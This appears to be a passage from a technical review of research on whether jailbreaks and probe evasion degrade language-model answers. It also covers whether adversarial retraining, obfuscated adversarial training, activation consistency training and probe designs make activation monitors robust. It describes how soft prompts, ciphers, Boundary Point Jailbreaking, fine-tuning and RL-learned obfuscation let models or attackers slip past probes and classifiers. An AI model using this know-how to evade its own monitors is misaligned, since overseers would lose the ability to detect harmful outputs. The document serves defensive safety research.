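The network learns the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$ in training, and $\phi$ sets every number below a learned threshold to zero. Only a few of the numbers in $f$, called latents, are nonzero at once, so a single latent often responds to something recognizable, such as SQL code. The autoencoders in this experiment turn the 2,304 numbers of a Gemma-2-2b activation into 16,384 latents.

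The four detectors were:

- the highest value among 30 latents per layer that respond to SQL, which the researchers picked by hand
- logistic regression on all 16,384 latents
- logistic regression on the activations themselves
- an MLP probe on the activations

Each detector scored every token of the answer at every layer, took the highest score at each layer, and averaged those scores across layers. The hand-picked latents were sensitive to the threshold even without an attack. Bailey and colleagues report the latents' recall on ordinary SQL as 0% in one place and 91% in another, both at a 1% false positive rate, and as 100% at a 2% rate.

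A soft prompt optimized against each detector reduced its recall to nearly zero, and almost all the answers still contained SQL, so by that measure hiding did not make them worse. Bailey and colleagues then checked whether the queries were correct. They gave the model 210 questions, ran its queries on a PostgreSQL database and compared the returned entries with those of a reference query. They also varied how much the attacker had to hide by increasing the number of model layers the detectors read, from the first few to all 26.

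The more layers had to look harmless, the fewer queries were correct. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the correlation between the number of layers and two outcomes:

| Detector | Correlation with correct queries | Correlation with recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked latents | −0.88 to −0.77 | −0.25 to 0.33 |
| Logistic regression on latents | −0.92 to −0.80 | 0.34 to 0.71 |
| Logistic regression on activations | −0.88 to −0.70 | −0.44 to 0.33 |
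| MLP on activations | −0.82 to −0.57 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

A correlation measures how steadily accuracy fell, not how far. A fall from 40% to 39% to 38% would give a correlation of −1, and so would a fall from 40% to 20% to 0%. Bailey and colleagues report that accuracy fell somewhat more against the two detectors built on sparse autoencoders. Logistic regression on latents was the hardest for the attacker, because adding layers also raised its recall. For the other three, the recall intervals include zero, so adding layers made evasion reduce accuracy more but did not clearly make the detectors harder to evade.

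The researchers suggest that the autoencoder-based detectors may cover more of the features the model uses to write SQL, so that hiding from them removes more of what the model needs. They add that one case can't support a broad conclusion.

Soft prompts can make a model worse for reasons unrelated to hiding, but every attack here used one, so that alone can't explain why accuracy kept falling as the number of layers grew. A weak search might explain it, because hiding in 26 layers is a harder optimization problem than hiding in five, and a search that stops too early may miss the best soft prompt. A better attack could then avoid part of the measured drop in accuracy.

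### Why harmful requests showed no such cost

When Bailey and colleagues hid harmful requests from probes, the jailbreak rate stayed near 90%. One explanation is that the requests were too easy to reveal a loss in answer quality. The StrongREJECT grader scores only the text, so detailed, confident instructions can get full marks even if they give a wrong temperature. Similarly, nearly all the hidden SQL answers would have passed if the researchers had only checked that they contained SQL.

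Small losses also add up over long tasks. Suppose hiding lowers the chance that the model gets a step right from 99% to 97%. Hardly anyone would notice the difference on a one-step question, but if errors are independent, the chance of completing a task that needs 30 correct steps falls from 74% to 40%.

But hiding harmfulness may really worsen the model's answers less than hiding SQL does. A model presumably needs its internal representation of SQL to write a query, and the SQL detectors detect signs of that representation. If a harmfulness probe detects only a by-product, such as the model's assessment that a request is dangerous, an attacker could remove that signal without making the answer worse, even on hard questions. The two experiments differ in both the task and what is hidden, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

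### What it costs to evade text classifiers

More measurements exist for attacks on classifiers that read text. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split a request into fragments and disguise the answer. They measured how the attacks affected accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without an attack, 32.3% under the first attack and 49% under the second.

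Guessing alone gets 25%, so the loss is larger than it looks. Without an attack, the model scored 49.2 points above guessing. The first attack cut that advantage to 7.3 points, a loss of about 85%, and the second cut it by about half. The gap between the two attacks worries Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers can develop others that preserve more of the model's ability.

Disguising text probably makes the model's answers so much worse because the model has to reason and handle the disguise at the same time. Guo (2026), in *All Code, No Thought*, found that current models are poor at reasoning in ciphered text and improve only slowly with more training on it.

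The term "jailbreak tax" comes from Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They needed questions with known answers, which harmful requests rarely have, so they took ordinary math and biology questions and made models refuse them. For some models they used instructions or additional training. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they reworded math problems to be about bombs and similar topics, which triggered the model's existing refusals. They define the tax as the share of accuracy lost:

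$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{jail}}}{A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and $A_{\text{jail}}$ is its accuracy under the jailbreak, counting only the questions it answers. If a model with a base accuracy of 80% answers 50 of 100 questions under a jailbreak and gets 30 right, $A_{\text{jail}}$ is 60% and the tax is 25%, although the attacker gets 30 correct answers instead of 80.

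The eight attacks tested reduced the model's accuracy on math by anywhere from almost nothing to 92%. Attacks in which a second language model rewrites the request caused the largest drops, while one that fills the prompt with examples of answered questions caused a very small one. How often an attack succeeded did not predict how much accuracy fell. So this loss, called the jailbreak tax, is common, but an attacker who can choose among methods can often avoid it.

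### Stronger models lose less

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of measurement on newer models. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced red-teamers, to five Claude models and tested the models on five sets of biology and other science questions. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% at its maximum thinking setting.

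Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement between versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The kind of attack may explain the difference. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 use ciphers, and Zhu and colleagues found that weaker models often fail because they can't decode the question. A stronger model can decode it, but if a second language model garbles the question while rewriting it, even a very strong model may be unable to recover what was lost.

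The two studies' findings also differ on whether harder tasks bring larger losses. Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires the most reasoning of their five tests, and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary experiment on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost about 40%. These results fit the idea that easy tasks understate the loss, though Zhu and colleagues call the pattern across their tests only suggestive because there were just five. Nikolić and colleagues saw no general increase with difficulty, and two of the attacks most harmful to performance caused their largest losses on grade-school math.

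The accuracy that remains after a jailbreak matters more to an attacker than the percentage lost, and a model can still be very capable after a moderate loss. Under the average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking did better on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. Of those that still do, Boundary Point Jailbreaking worried Zhu and colleagues most. This automated attack needs no access to the classifier's internals. It evaded the classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful prompts, depending on the model, and reduced accuracy by less than 5% on all three models that the classifiers protect. Variants that evaded the classifier better did not reduce accuracy more. Zhu and colleagues work at Anthropic, which uses probes itself, and they conclude that safety cases shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making a model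 much less capable.

### Why a probe might be more expensive to evade

Zhu and colleagues suspect that Boundary Point Jailbreaking degrades answers so little because the added text misleads the classifier but leaves the question unchanged, so the model can ignore that text and answer normally. This is possible because the classifier and the model are separate networks. An attacker can't fool a probe without changing the model's own activations. If the change affects something the model needs, the answer gets worse, as it did with SQL. The small loss in answer quality when evading text classifiers is therefore only indirect evidence about probes.

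An attacker who can fine-tune the model has more options. *Trojan-Speak* (Sel, He et al., 2026) reports that fine-tuned models evaded text classifiers with little loss of capability, though activation probes still detected the harmful content. The probes' AUROC was 0.97 to 0.99, which doesn't show how much they would catch at a 1% false positive rate. But *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano et al., 2025) reports only small losses on standard benchmarks for models fine-tuned to hide from activation probes. Neither result applies to a customer who can only send prompts, but both are reasons not to expect evasion to make answers much worse when the attacker can change the model's weights.

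### What would show that the tax is dependable

A better test would combine the two methods. Researchers could take difficult questions with known answers, train a model to refuse them and a probe to detect them, and then measure accuracy with no attack, with a jailbreak, and with a jailbreak that also evades the probe. This would separate the jailbreak tax from the obfuscation tax. They should also run attacks that evade a probe whose direction is chosen at random. If accuracy falls as much as it does with the trained probe, the loss comes from disturbing the activations in general, and the features the trained probe detects aren't especially important to the model's answers.

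The questions should require many correct steps, because a loss in performance may not show up on one-step questions. The test should also include models of several sizes. Gemma-2-2b, with about 2 billion parameters, may write poor SQL under attack just because its ability is limited to begin with. If the obfuscation tax shrinks with capability as quickly as the jailbreak tax did in Zhu and colleagues' tests, it will offer the least protection against misuse of the most capable models, which could do the most damage.

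The attacker should also try to preserve the quality of the answers. In the SQL experiment, the soft prompts were optimized to reproduce reference queries from a different dataset, without checking whether the queries returned the right results. An attacker who selected for correct results might find a soft prompt that evades the probe just as well with less loss of accuracy. Researchers could report the highest accuracy that any attack reaches at each level of recall, and how this changes as the attacks get more computing time. A loss of accuracy that stays the same after much longer searches would be far more convincing than one measured with a single attack.

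The protection a tax gives also depends on how easily the attacker can recognize a wrong answer. Suppose hiding lowers the share of correct answers from 60% to 30%. An attacker who asks five times still has an 83% chance of getting at least one correct answer ($1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$), if the errors are independent. If the attacker wants working code, they can run all five versions and keep one that works. Testing each version of a laboratory procedure may take weeks and use scarce materials, so the same tax would hinder an attacker who wants such a procedure much more.

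## Does retraining against past attacks make a detector robust?

A developer who discovers an attack that evades a detector can add the attack's activations to the harmful training examples and retrain the detector to catch the same attack next time. Adversarial retraining repeats this process in the hope that attackers will eventually run out of ways to evade the detector.

### Retraining as a game

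Let $\theta$ be the numbers a detector learns in training, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of all attacks open to the attacker. The loss $L(\theta, a)$ is the share of harmful requests for which attack $a$ gets a harmful, usable answer without setting off the detector, at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless chats. The defender wants the detector with the smallest worst-case loss:

$$v = \min_{\theta} \, \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \, L(\theta, a)$$

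If $v$ were 0.05, some detector would hold every possible attack to a success rate of 5% or less. The defender can't try every attack, so after $t$ rounds they train on the attacks found so far:

$$\theta_t = \arg\min_{\theta} \, \max_{i \le t} \, L(\theta, a_i)$$

The attacker then searches for a new attack that does as much damage as possible against $\theta_t$, and the next round begins.

Two losses measure the game's progress, and the game has converged when they are equal. The first is the loss on known attacks, which is at most $v$ if training finds the best detector for them, because the known attacks are only some of the possible ones. The second is the current detector's loss on the newest attack, which is its worst-case loss, or at least the worst known so far.

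Suppose that after 10 rounds of retraining, the detector's loss is 0.02 on known attacks and 0.90 on the newest one, and that after 200 rounds these losses are 0.08 and 0.10. No detector of this type could then do better than 0.08, and the current one would be close to that unless the attacker had missed a stronger attack. In an experiment, convergence would appear as rising recall on each new attack, or as a falling jailbreak rate among the attacks that still evade the detector.

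### More than 70 rounds

Bailey and colleagues tested repeated retraining on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each round, the attacker optimized a new soft prompt to jailbreak the model and evade the current probe. The defender then retrained the probe on the activations from that attack and all earlier ones.

A single linear probe might fail just because one flat boundary can't cover all the attacks, so they used two designs that could learn many attacks at once. One was an MLP probe. The other was an ensemble that gained one mean-difference probe per round, fitted to the latest attack. The ensemble's score is the highest cosine similarity between the activation and any of its probes' directions.

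In every round, the retrained probe caught all earlier attacks, but the attacker still found a new soft prompt that evaded it. This continued for more than 70 rounds, with no clear sign that the defender was improving. The final probe scored the newest attack as low as it scored harmless chats.

The jailbreak rate stayed high against the MLP probe, but against the ensemble it varied a lot between rounds and averaged about 50%. Retraining may have begun to force the attacker into activations that produce worse answers, but Bailey and colleagues suspect that some of the searches failed. Running several searches per round and keeping the best would help distinguish these explanations. If half of all searches fail by chance, four searches would include at least one success 94% of the time ($1 - 0.5^4 \approx 0.94$), and the average rate should rise sharply. If the ensemble limits the attacker,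 extra searches should help much less.

Bailey and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions. The activations from attacks moved around within the harmless cluster from round to round. The plot exaggerates the overlap, because the final MLP probe separated all the earlier attacks from harmless chats in the full 4,096-dimensional space. But the locations of the earlier attacks did not predict where the next one would be.

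In the experiment, retraining on dozens of attacks didn't protect these probes against the next one. We can infer little about $v$ from this. The loss on known attacks never rose above zero, so a detector that stops every attack may exist, and retraining may be a poor way to find it. Bailey and colleagues also tested only input-based probes against soft prompts, and they say a much longer game might still converge.

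The setup favored the defender by providing every successful attack for training. A real developer learns of an attack that evades the detector only if another safeguard catches it, a tester finds it or a user reports it. But the attacker also had an advantage, white-box access to each new version of the probe.

Retraining did help, because none of the old soft prompts worked against the final probe. This means that a company can stop people from using a jailbreak they copied online by retraining its detector on it. Only people who can develop a new attack remain a threat, and their number depends on how hard one is to develop.

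### Training the model to be easier to monitor

A developer can try to raise that cost by retraining the model instead of the probe. Bailey and colleagues call their version obfuscated adversarial training. It works as follows:

1. Train a probe on harmful and harmless text, then freeze it.
2. Search for soft prompts that jailbreak the model and evade the probe.
3. Change the model's weights so that the frozen probe detects these attacks again.
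4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Obfuscated adversarial training was inspired by latent adversarial training, but it trains the model to keep its harmful activations detectable by the probe rather than to behave safely.

Bailey and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a logistic regression probe, and then attacked the result with a single soft prompt meant to work on many requests:

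| | Ordinary model | After obfuscated adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Attack steps | 256 | 16,384 |
| Time on one GPU | about 10 minutes | about 10 hours |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 0% | 0% |
| Jailbreak rate | 95% | 35% |

The attack on the retrained model took 64 times as many steps and jailbroke it 35% of the time, down from 95% before retraining. The ratio compares only two runs with different final jailbreak rates, so we can't tell from it how long the attacker would need to get back to 95%, or whether a shorter attack would also have reached 35%. Bailey and colleagues expect that a longer search, or one that gave more weight to jailbreaking, would do better than 35%.

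An attacker might also combine several soft prompts. If each one worked on a random 35% of requests, independently of the others, at least one of seven would work on about 95% of requests ($1 - 0.65^7 \approx 0.95$). Finding all seven would take about 70 hours, compared with 10 minutes for the ordinary model. In practice the prompts would probably tend to fail on the same requests, so the attacker would need more of them and more time to find them.

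Even 70 hours on one GPU would cost only $210 at a rental price of $3 an hour, which almost anyone could afford, and the attacker could then reuse the prompts. The extra time would matter more for hard-token attacks, which already needed long runs for each request. A search that now takes 10 hours would take 640 hours, or almost four weeks, if it took 64 times as long. But Bailey and colleagues attacked the retrained model only with soft prompts, so the factor of 64 may not apply to text.

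A September 2026 analysis examined two smaller models trained in this way, the versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Six frozen linear probes monitored each model. The attack altered the vectors of the request's own words, so like a soft prompt it requires white-box access. As the search grew longer, the probes caught fewer of the attacked conversations:

| Attack steps | Caught, 1 billion parameters | Caught, 3 billion parameters |
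|---|---|---|
| 32 | 22% | 62% |
| 64 | 2% | 35% |
| 128 | 0% | 13% |
| 256 | 0% | 0% |

At 256 steps, hiding from the probes made the answers only slightly worse, as measured by StrongREJECT. They scored about 0.81 on average, compared with about 0.85 for an attack that ignored the probes and was caught every time.

The analysis also suggests that the defense failed differently in the two models. Training had added weights that shift harmful activations in the direction the probes measure. In the smaller model, this shift grew slightly under attack, by 0.019 on average at the layers with probes, but the total output of the same parts of the model moved 0.307 in the opposite direction, about 16 times as far. In the larger model, the strongest attack reduced the shift from the added weights by about 65%.

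These results come from one trained model of each size and were not compared with models that lacked the training. They show that the defense failed, but not how much harder it made the attack. The zero at 256 steps comes from 60 cases per model, but these are 20 requests attacked three times each, so the sample is effectively as small as the one in Bailey and colleagues' hard-token tests.

### Why a frozen probe is a weak target

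A model can satisfy a frozen probe without changing in the way the developer intended. In obfuscated adversarial training, it might learn to put the signal the probe detects in a part of the activations that the answer doesn't depend on. An attacker could then remove the signal and still get the answer. The Llama 3.2 results fit this explanation, although they don't prove it.

The same shortcut is easier to see when the training goal is reversed. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes an attempt to make models less harmful by training them to score lower on a harmfulness probe. The researchers used Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed and an early Mistral model that had never learned to refuse.

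When the researchers froze the probe, the models' activations soon moved across its boundary and satisfied it completely, but the models still gave harmful answers, and their average StrongREJECT score stayed above 0.40. When the researchers updated the probe after every change to the model, harmful answers became much rarer and the models' general abilities changed little.

This kind of harmlessness has drawbacks. The models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Instead, they often reinterpreted the requests. For example, one model answered a request about bombs with a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers were broken text, especially those from the Mistral model.

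The researchers also tried a standard method for removing refusals from a model's weights. It raised the ordinary Llama's score from 0.09 to 0.76 but changed the scores of the models trained with updated probes by at most 0.07. This makes sense, since those models hardly relied on refusals. The researchers point out that none of their attacks targeted the probe training, so the results can't establish that the models are secure.

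Linear probes trained from scratch on the finished models could still detect harmfulness, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) likewise found that retrained probes regained high accuracy after models had trained against earlier ones. The original probes partly failed after supervised training, in which the model imitates example answers, but stayed useful after training on preferences between pairs of answers.

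It would be a mistake to conclude from this that retraining makes a detector robust. A new probe learns from activations that the model has already produced, so the defender moves last. A deployed detector has to face attacks that come after it. The defender can only gain by moving last:

$$\max_{a} \, \min_{\theta} \, L(\theta, a) \;\le\; \min_{\theta} \, \max_{a} \, L(\theta, a)$$

Recovering a signal after the fact shows how well a defender can do when choosing a detector after seeing the attack. In the 70-round game, the defender also did perfectly on every attack already seen. But robustness to adaptive attacks depends on how well a detector does when the attacker chooses an attack after seeing the detector.

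Training a new detector after the attack doesn't always work either. Bailey and colleagues planted backdoors in models and trained the models to hide them from a logistic regression probe. A probe trained on other examples had a slightly different direction and could still detect the backdoor. But when they trained the model against 48 probes with nearly perpendicular directions, new probes missed the backdoor too.

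Obfuscated adversarial training might work better if the probe were updated along with the model, so that the model couldn't learn to produce a signal that only one old probe detects. Bailey and colleagues kept their probe frozen throughout, while the 70-round game updated the probe but not the model. Updating both would show whether the method fails because the probe is frozen or because even a model trained to keep its harmful activations detectable can't do so.

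### Hardening the model's behavior

Other methods use activations to make the model refuse more reliably, without adding a detector. Refusal-feature adversarial training, an early example, deletes the refusal direction from the activations while the model processes harmful requests, and trains the model to refuse them anyway. The deletion stands in for a jailbreak, so the developer doesn't have to search for a new attack at every training step.

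Activation consistency training uses real jailbreaks instead. Each training pair consists of a plain harmful request and a disguised version of it. The two usually share only their last few tokens, which are formatting marks that the chat system adds before the model answers. The method compares the activations at these tokens in every layer and trains the model to reduce the difference:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{t} \big\lVert h^{\text{new}}_{\ell, t}(\text{disguised}) - h^{\text{old}}_{\ell, t}(\text{plain}) \big\rVert^2$$

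Here $\ell$ runs over the layers and $t$ over the shared tokens, $h^{\text{old}}$ comes from the original model, and $h^{\text{new}}$ comes from the model in training. If the difference becomes small, the model begins its answer in nearly the same state for both versions of the request, so it should refuse the disguised one if it refuses the plain one. A second term keeps the activations on harmless prompts close to those of the original model.

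Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested the method on five open models that write out their reasoning before they answer, using about 100 pairs per model. For comparison, they also trained each model on outputs, teaching it to give the disguised request the same answer that the original model gave the plain one.

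For each defended model, Shah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate language model as an attacker. The attacker saw the target's replies and the harmfulness score of each, and had up to 40 tries per request. The table gives the share of requests for which at least one try succeeded:

| Model | No defense | Trained on outputs | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
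| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% |

These are large reductions against an attacker that had learned from each defended model. Training on activations did at least as well as training on outputs in every case. One reason may be that training on activations takes effect before the model starts to reason. When Shah and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with arguments for complying, the models trained on activations still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those trained on outputs often complied.

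The attackers may have been weaker than the table suggests. Fixed jailbreaks, which were not tailored to the defense, succeeded 51% of the time on the Qwen3-1.7B model trained on outputs. The trained attacker succeeded on only 36% of requests against the same model, even with 40 tries at each. The two tests used different prompts, but a strong adaptive attacker should not do worse than fixed jailbreaks. The attacker's training had probably stalled on this model and may have stalled on others too.

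Shah and colleagues did not test white-box attacks, but their analysis suggests a target for one. They found that the training had shifted the activations roughly along a single direction in each layer. When they subtracted enough of this direction from the defended Qwen3-8B, it complied with most jailbreaks again. An attacker with full access could look for a soft prompt that has the same effect. The shift was less clean in three of the other models, where subtracting the direction undid the defense only partly or not clearly.

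But training on activations also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by between 2.7 and 7.9 percentage points. The largest drop was in GPT-OSS-20B, from 83.1% to 75.2%.

The method did much worse against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or other data the model processes. On one set of tasks, fixed injections succeeded in 0.7% of attempts against the defended Qwen3-8B, while a trained attacker with eight tries per task succeeded on 59% of tasks. Eight independent tries at 0.7% would succeed on about 5.5% of tasks, so the extra tries alone don't explain the gap. The trained attacker's success rate against the other models ranged from 37% against GPT-OSS-20B to nearly 100% against Gemma-4-E4B.

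Shah and colleagues did not put a probe on their models, so these results don't show whether activation consistency training would make a detector more robust. It might help an input-based probe, because a disguised request that produces the same activations as a plain one should get the same score. But the model's refusals and the probe would then depend on the same few tokens. An attack that kept the activations at those tokens from looking harmful could get past both, much as some jailbreaks of the circuit-breaker model evaded separate probes.

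## Do better probes, more layers and ensembles help?

Besides retraining a detector on different examples, a developer can change which tokens and layers it uses, how it combines many scores into one, and how many detectors run together. Most published comparisons of these designs use fixed collections of jailbreaks that weren't written to evade the detector. A design that catches more of these jailbreaks is better at stopping attacks people already use, but it may be no harder to evade on purpose, and far fewer experiments test this.

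### Reading the answer instead of the prompt

An attack on an input-based probe only has to make the end of the prompt look harmless, while an attack on a generation-based probe has to keep the score low throughout the harmful answer. Transfer tests by Bailey and colleagues suggest that generation-based probes are harder to fool. Soft prompts optimized against generation-based probes also fooled input-based ones, but those optimized against input-based probes did not fool generation-based ones.

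Using a small neural network (an MLP) instead of a linear probe gave no such advantage against soft prompts. Prompts optimized against a logistic regression probe also got past MLP probes.

The results for text attacks are more encouraging. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Bailey and colleagues report that some probe architectures are more robust than others, and an online summary of the work identifies generation-based MLP probes as the most resistant to hard-token attacks. The earlier version tested hard-token attacks on only 20 requests, too few to rank similar designs, so the evidence for probing activations from the model's answer is stronger than the evidence for choosing an MLP over logistic regression. No design that Bailey and colleagues tested withstood soft prompts.

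Input-based probes also have problems even without an adaptive attacker. *False Sense of Security* (2026) reports that probes for malicious prompts learn trigger words and typical instruction patterns, and that simple methods based on short word sequences do about as well. David, Fomin and LeVi found in *Latent Undertow* that an ordinary typo rotated the direction a probe reads by 43 to 56 degrees at the altered token. The effect mostly faded within about ten tokens, so if a probe reads only the last position, a typo near the end of the prompt can disturb it much more than the same typo earlier.

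### Training a probe to score every token

A probe that monitors an answer has to score each token, but its training labels usually apply to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations start with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training marks that paragraph as harmful in one conversation and harmless in the other, so the probe learns to give it a 50% chance of harm.

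Cunningham and colleagues change the training in two ways. They first average the probe's raw scores $z_t$, which are logits, over the last $M$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

They then give more weight to errors at tokens with high scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t \, \ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

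Here $y$ is the label of the whole conversation, $T$ is its length in tokens, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, which measures how far a predicted probability is from the label. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favor the highest scores. Cunningham and colleagues used $M = 16$ and $\tau = 1$.

Averaging keeps one stray token from raising an alarm, as the moving average does when the probe is in use. The weights solve the problem of the shared paragraph. A token with an average of −4 gets about one three-thousandth of the weight of a token with an average of 4 ($e^{-8} \approx 0.0003$), so the probe can score the opening as harmless while adding almost nothing to the training loss, even if the conversation later turns harmful. In a harmless conversation, most of the weight falls on the highest scores, so training lowers the scores most likely to cause a false alarm.

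Each change helped the probe catch more of the recorded jailbreaks from earlier red-teaming, and the two together worked best. A window of around 16 tokens did better than much shorter or longer ones. Because all these comparisons use recorded attacks, they show that the probe learned more from its data but don't show that it became harder to evade.

Another approach is to improve the training labels. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) had a language model split each conversation into chunks, such as a single request or action, and label each one separately. They used over a million labeled chunks to train a probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and carries a running memory from token to token, so each score can also depend on earlier messages.

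The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks at a threshold that flagged at most 5% of difficult harmless conversations in the validation data. A monitor that used another language model, Kimi K3, to read the text caught 72.7%. Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks from the security company Gray Swan that had targeted Beam. The estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, so the probe flagged about 93% of the attacks that had worked. The attackers had adapted to Beam but not to the probe, so the replay doesn't show what they would have done if the probe had blocked them.

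### Averages, maxima and false alarms

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but the weights must add up to 1, so harmless tokens can dilute a harmful one in a very long prompt. Suppose one harmful token has a raw weight of $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ and every other token has a raw weight of 1. The harmful token gets 96% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 2.4% in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, where the score mostly reflects harmless text.

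Kramár and colleagues tried two remedies. Both start from $y_j$, the activation at token $j$ after a small network has processed it. The first, MultiMax, takes the highest score that any token gets from each of $H$ learned directions $v_i$, and adds these up:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{H} \max_{j} \,(v_i \cdot y_j)$$

The second, rolling attention, computes a weighted average within each window of $w$ tokens and then takes the highest. For a single direction $v$, this is

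$$s = \max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} a_j \,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} a_j}, \qquad a_j = e^{\,q \cdot y_j}$$

With $w = 10$, a harmful token competes for weight with nine others, however long the prompt is.

Probe design can greatly affect how well harmful requests hidden in very long inputs are detected. Among probes trained only on short prompts, a linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of these requests and an ordinary attention probe missed 88%, but the rolling attention probe that the researchers selected missed only 3%. An attention probe also trained on long prompts missed 1.3%, but training it took 22 times the resources.

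Taking the maximum score across tokens makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because each additional token is another chance to exceed the threshold. If a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt does so 59% of the time.

The table shows how often several designs missed attacks rewritten as stories and how often they flagged harmless prompts. One was found by AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and improves programs automatically.

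| Probe design | Story attacks missed | Everyday coding prompts flagged | Very long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 47.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 14.2% | 1.0% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 43.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention, with MultiMax after training | 3.9% | 1.9% | 44.0% | 70.5% |
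| Rolling attention (selected) | 42.5% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Rolling attention, with MultiMax after training | 23.0% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 11.5% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 27.6% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 6.6% |

The two designs that missed the fewest story attacks also flagged most of the harmless security conversations, so they were mainly more likely to flag any conversation, harmful or not. This may be partly because Kramár and colleagues set each design's threshold on validation data that contained no very long prompts and no harmless security conversations. The published percentages in the last column are all multiples of 1/61, so they probably come from only 61 conversations.

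Switching the rolling attention probe to MultiMax looks like a better tradeoff. The MultiMax version missed 23% of the story attacks instead of 42%, with little change in the false alarms shown here. However, it flagged 12.8% of short harmless security questions, up from 6.7%. Kramár and colleagues still selected the version without MultiMax because its results were less uncertain. The two versions and AlphaEvolve's design did not differ significantly in overall error.

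The story attacks did not target any of these probes, so the table doesn't show which design best resists an adaptive attacker. Kramár and colleagues first built a more elaborate attack, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote each request using feedback on whether the attack had succeeded. They dropped it because it did not work significantly better than a single rewrite.

Pooling also seems to matter when evasion is deliberate. Gupta and Jenner (2025) found in *RL-Obfuscation* that language models can learn to evade probes that average over tokens, while probes that use attention or take the maximum mostly resist this. Most of Bailey and colleagues' harmfulness probes averaged over tokens, which may have made them easier to evade. But their SQL detectors took the highest token score at each layer, and soft prompts still reduced recall to nearly zero, so taking the maximum does not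 protect against an attacker with full access.

### Reading more layers

Cunningham and colleagues also tested how many layers a probe should read. The probe that read all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 missed only about 1.4% of the recorded jailbreaks, and versions that read fewer layers missed more. Different layers therefore seem to hold different useful information about ordinary jailbreaks.

An adaptive attacker may gain from the way such a probe combines the layers. It adds up one contribution from each:

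$$z = b + \sum_{\ell} w_\ell \cdot h_\ell$$

If three layers contribute 4, 3 and −9, and $b$ is zero, the total is −2 and the probe scores the text as harmless, even though two layers indicate harm. An attacker who can't lower the score at one layer can compensate by lowering it at another. A detector that requires every layer to look normal prevents this. Derya and Sunar argue that JBShield was vulnerable partly because it extracted each of its concepts at a single layer, and their replacement reads several.

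However, soft prompts can satisfy many conditions at once. Bailey and colleagues optimized one so that a probe's scores, plotted by layer and token, formed a QR code linking to their paper's website, while the model still gave a harmful answer. The attack therefore controlled the scores at individual layers and tokens, not just their average.

Text prompts give an attacker much less control, so probing more layers may hinder customers of a hosted model more. It could also make evasion degrade the model's answers more, as it did when the model had to write SQL. Neither effect has been tested directly for text attacks on harmfulness probes.

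### What a second detector adds

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when their misses are independent, and 10% when they miss the same ones. In general, when the detectors miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, the share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses and $s_i$ is the standard deviation of detector $i$'s results, counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. In this example, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are both 0.3 and the result is $0.01 + 0.09\rho$, so a correlation of 0.5 lets 5.5% of attacks past both, more than five times as many as independent misses would.

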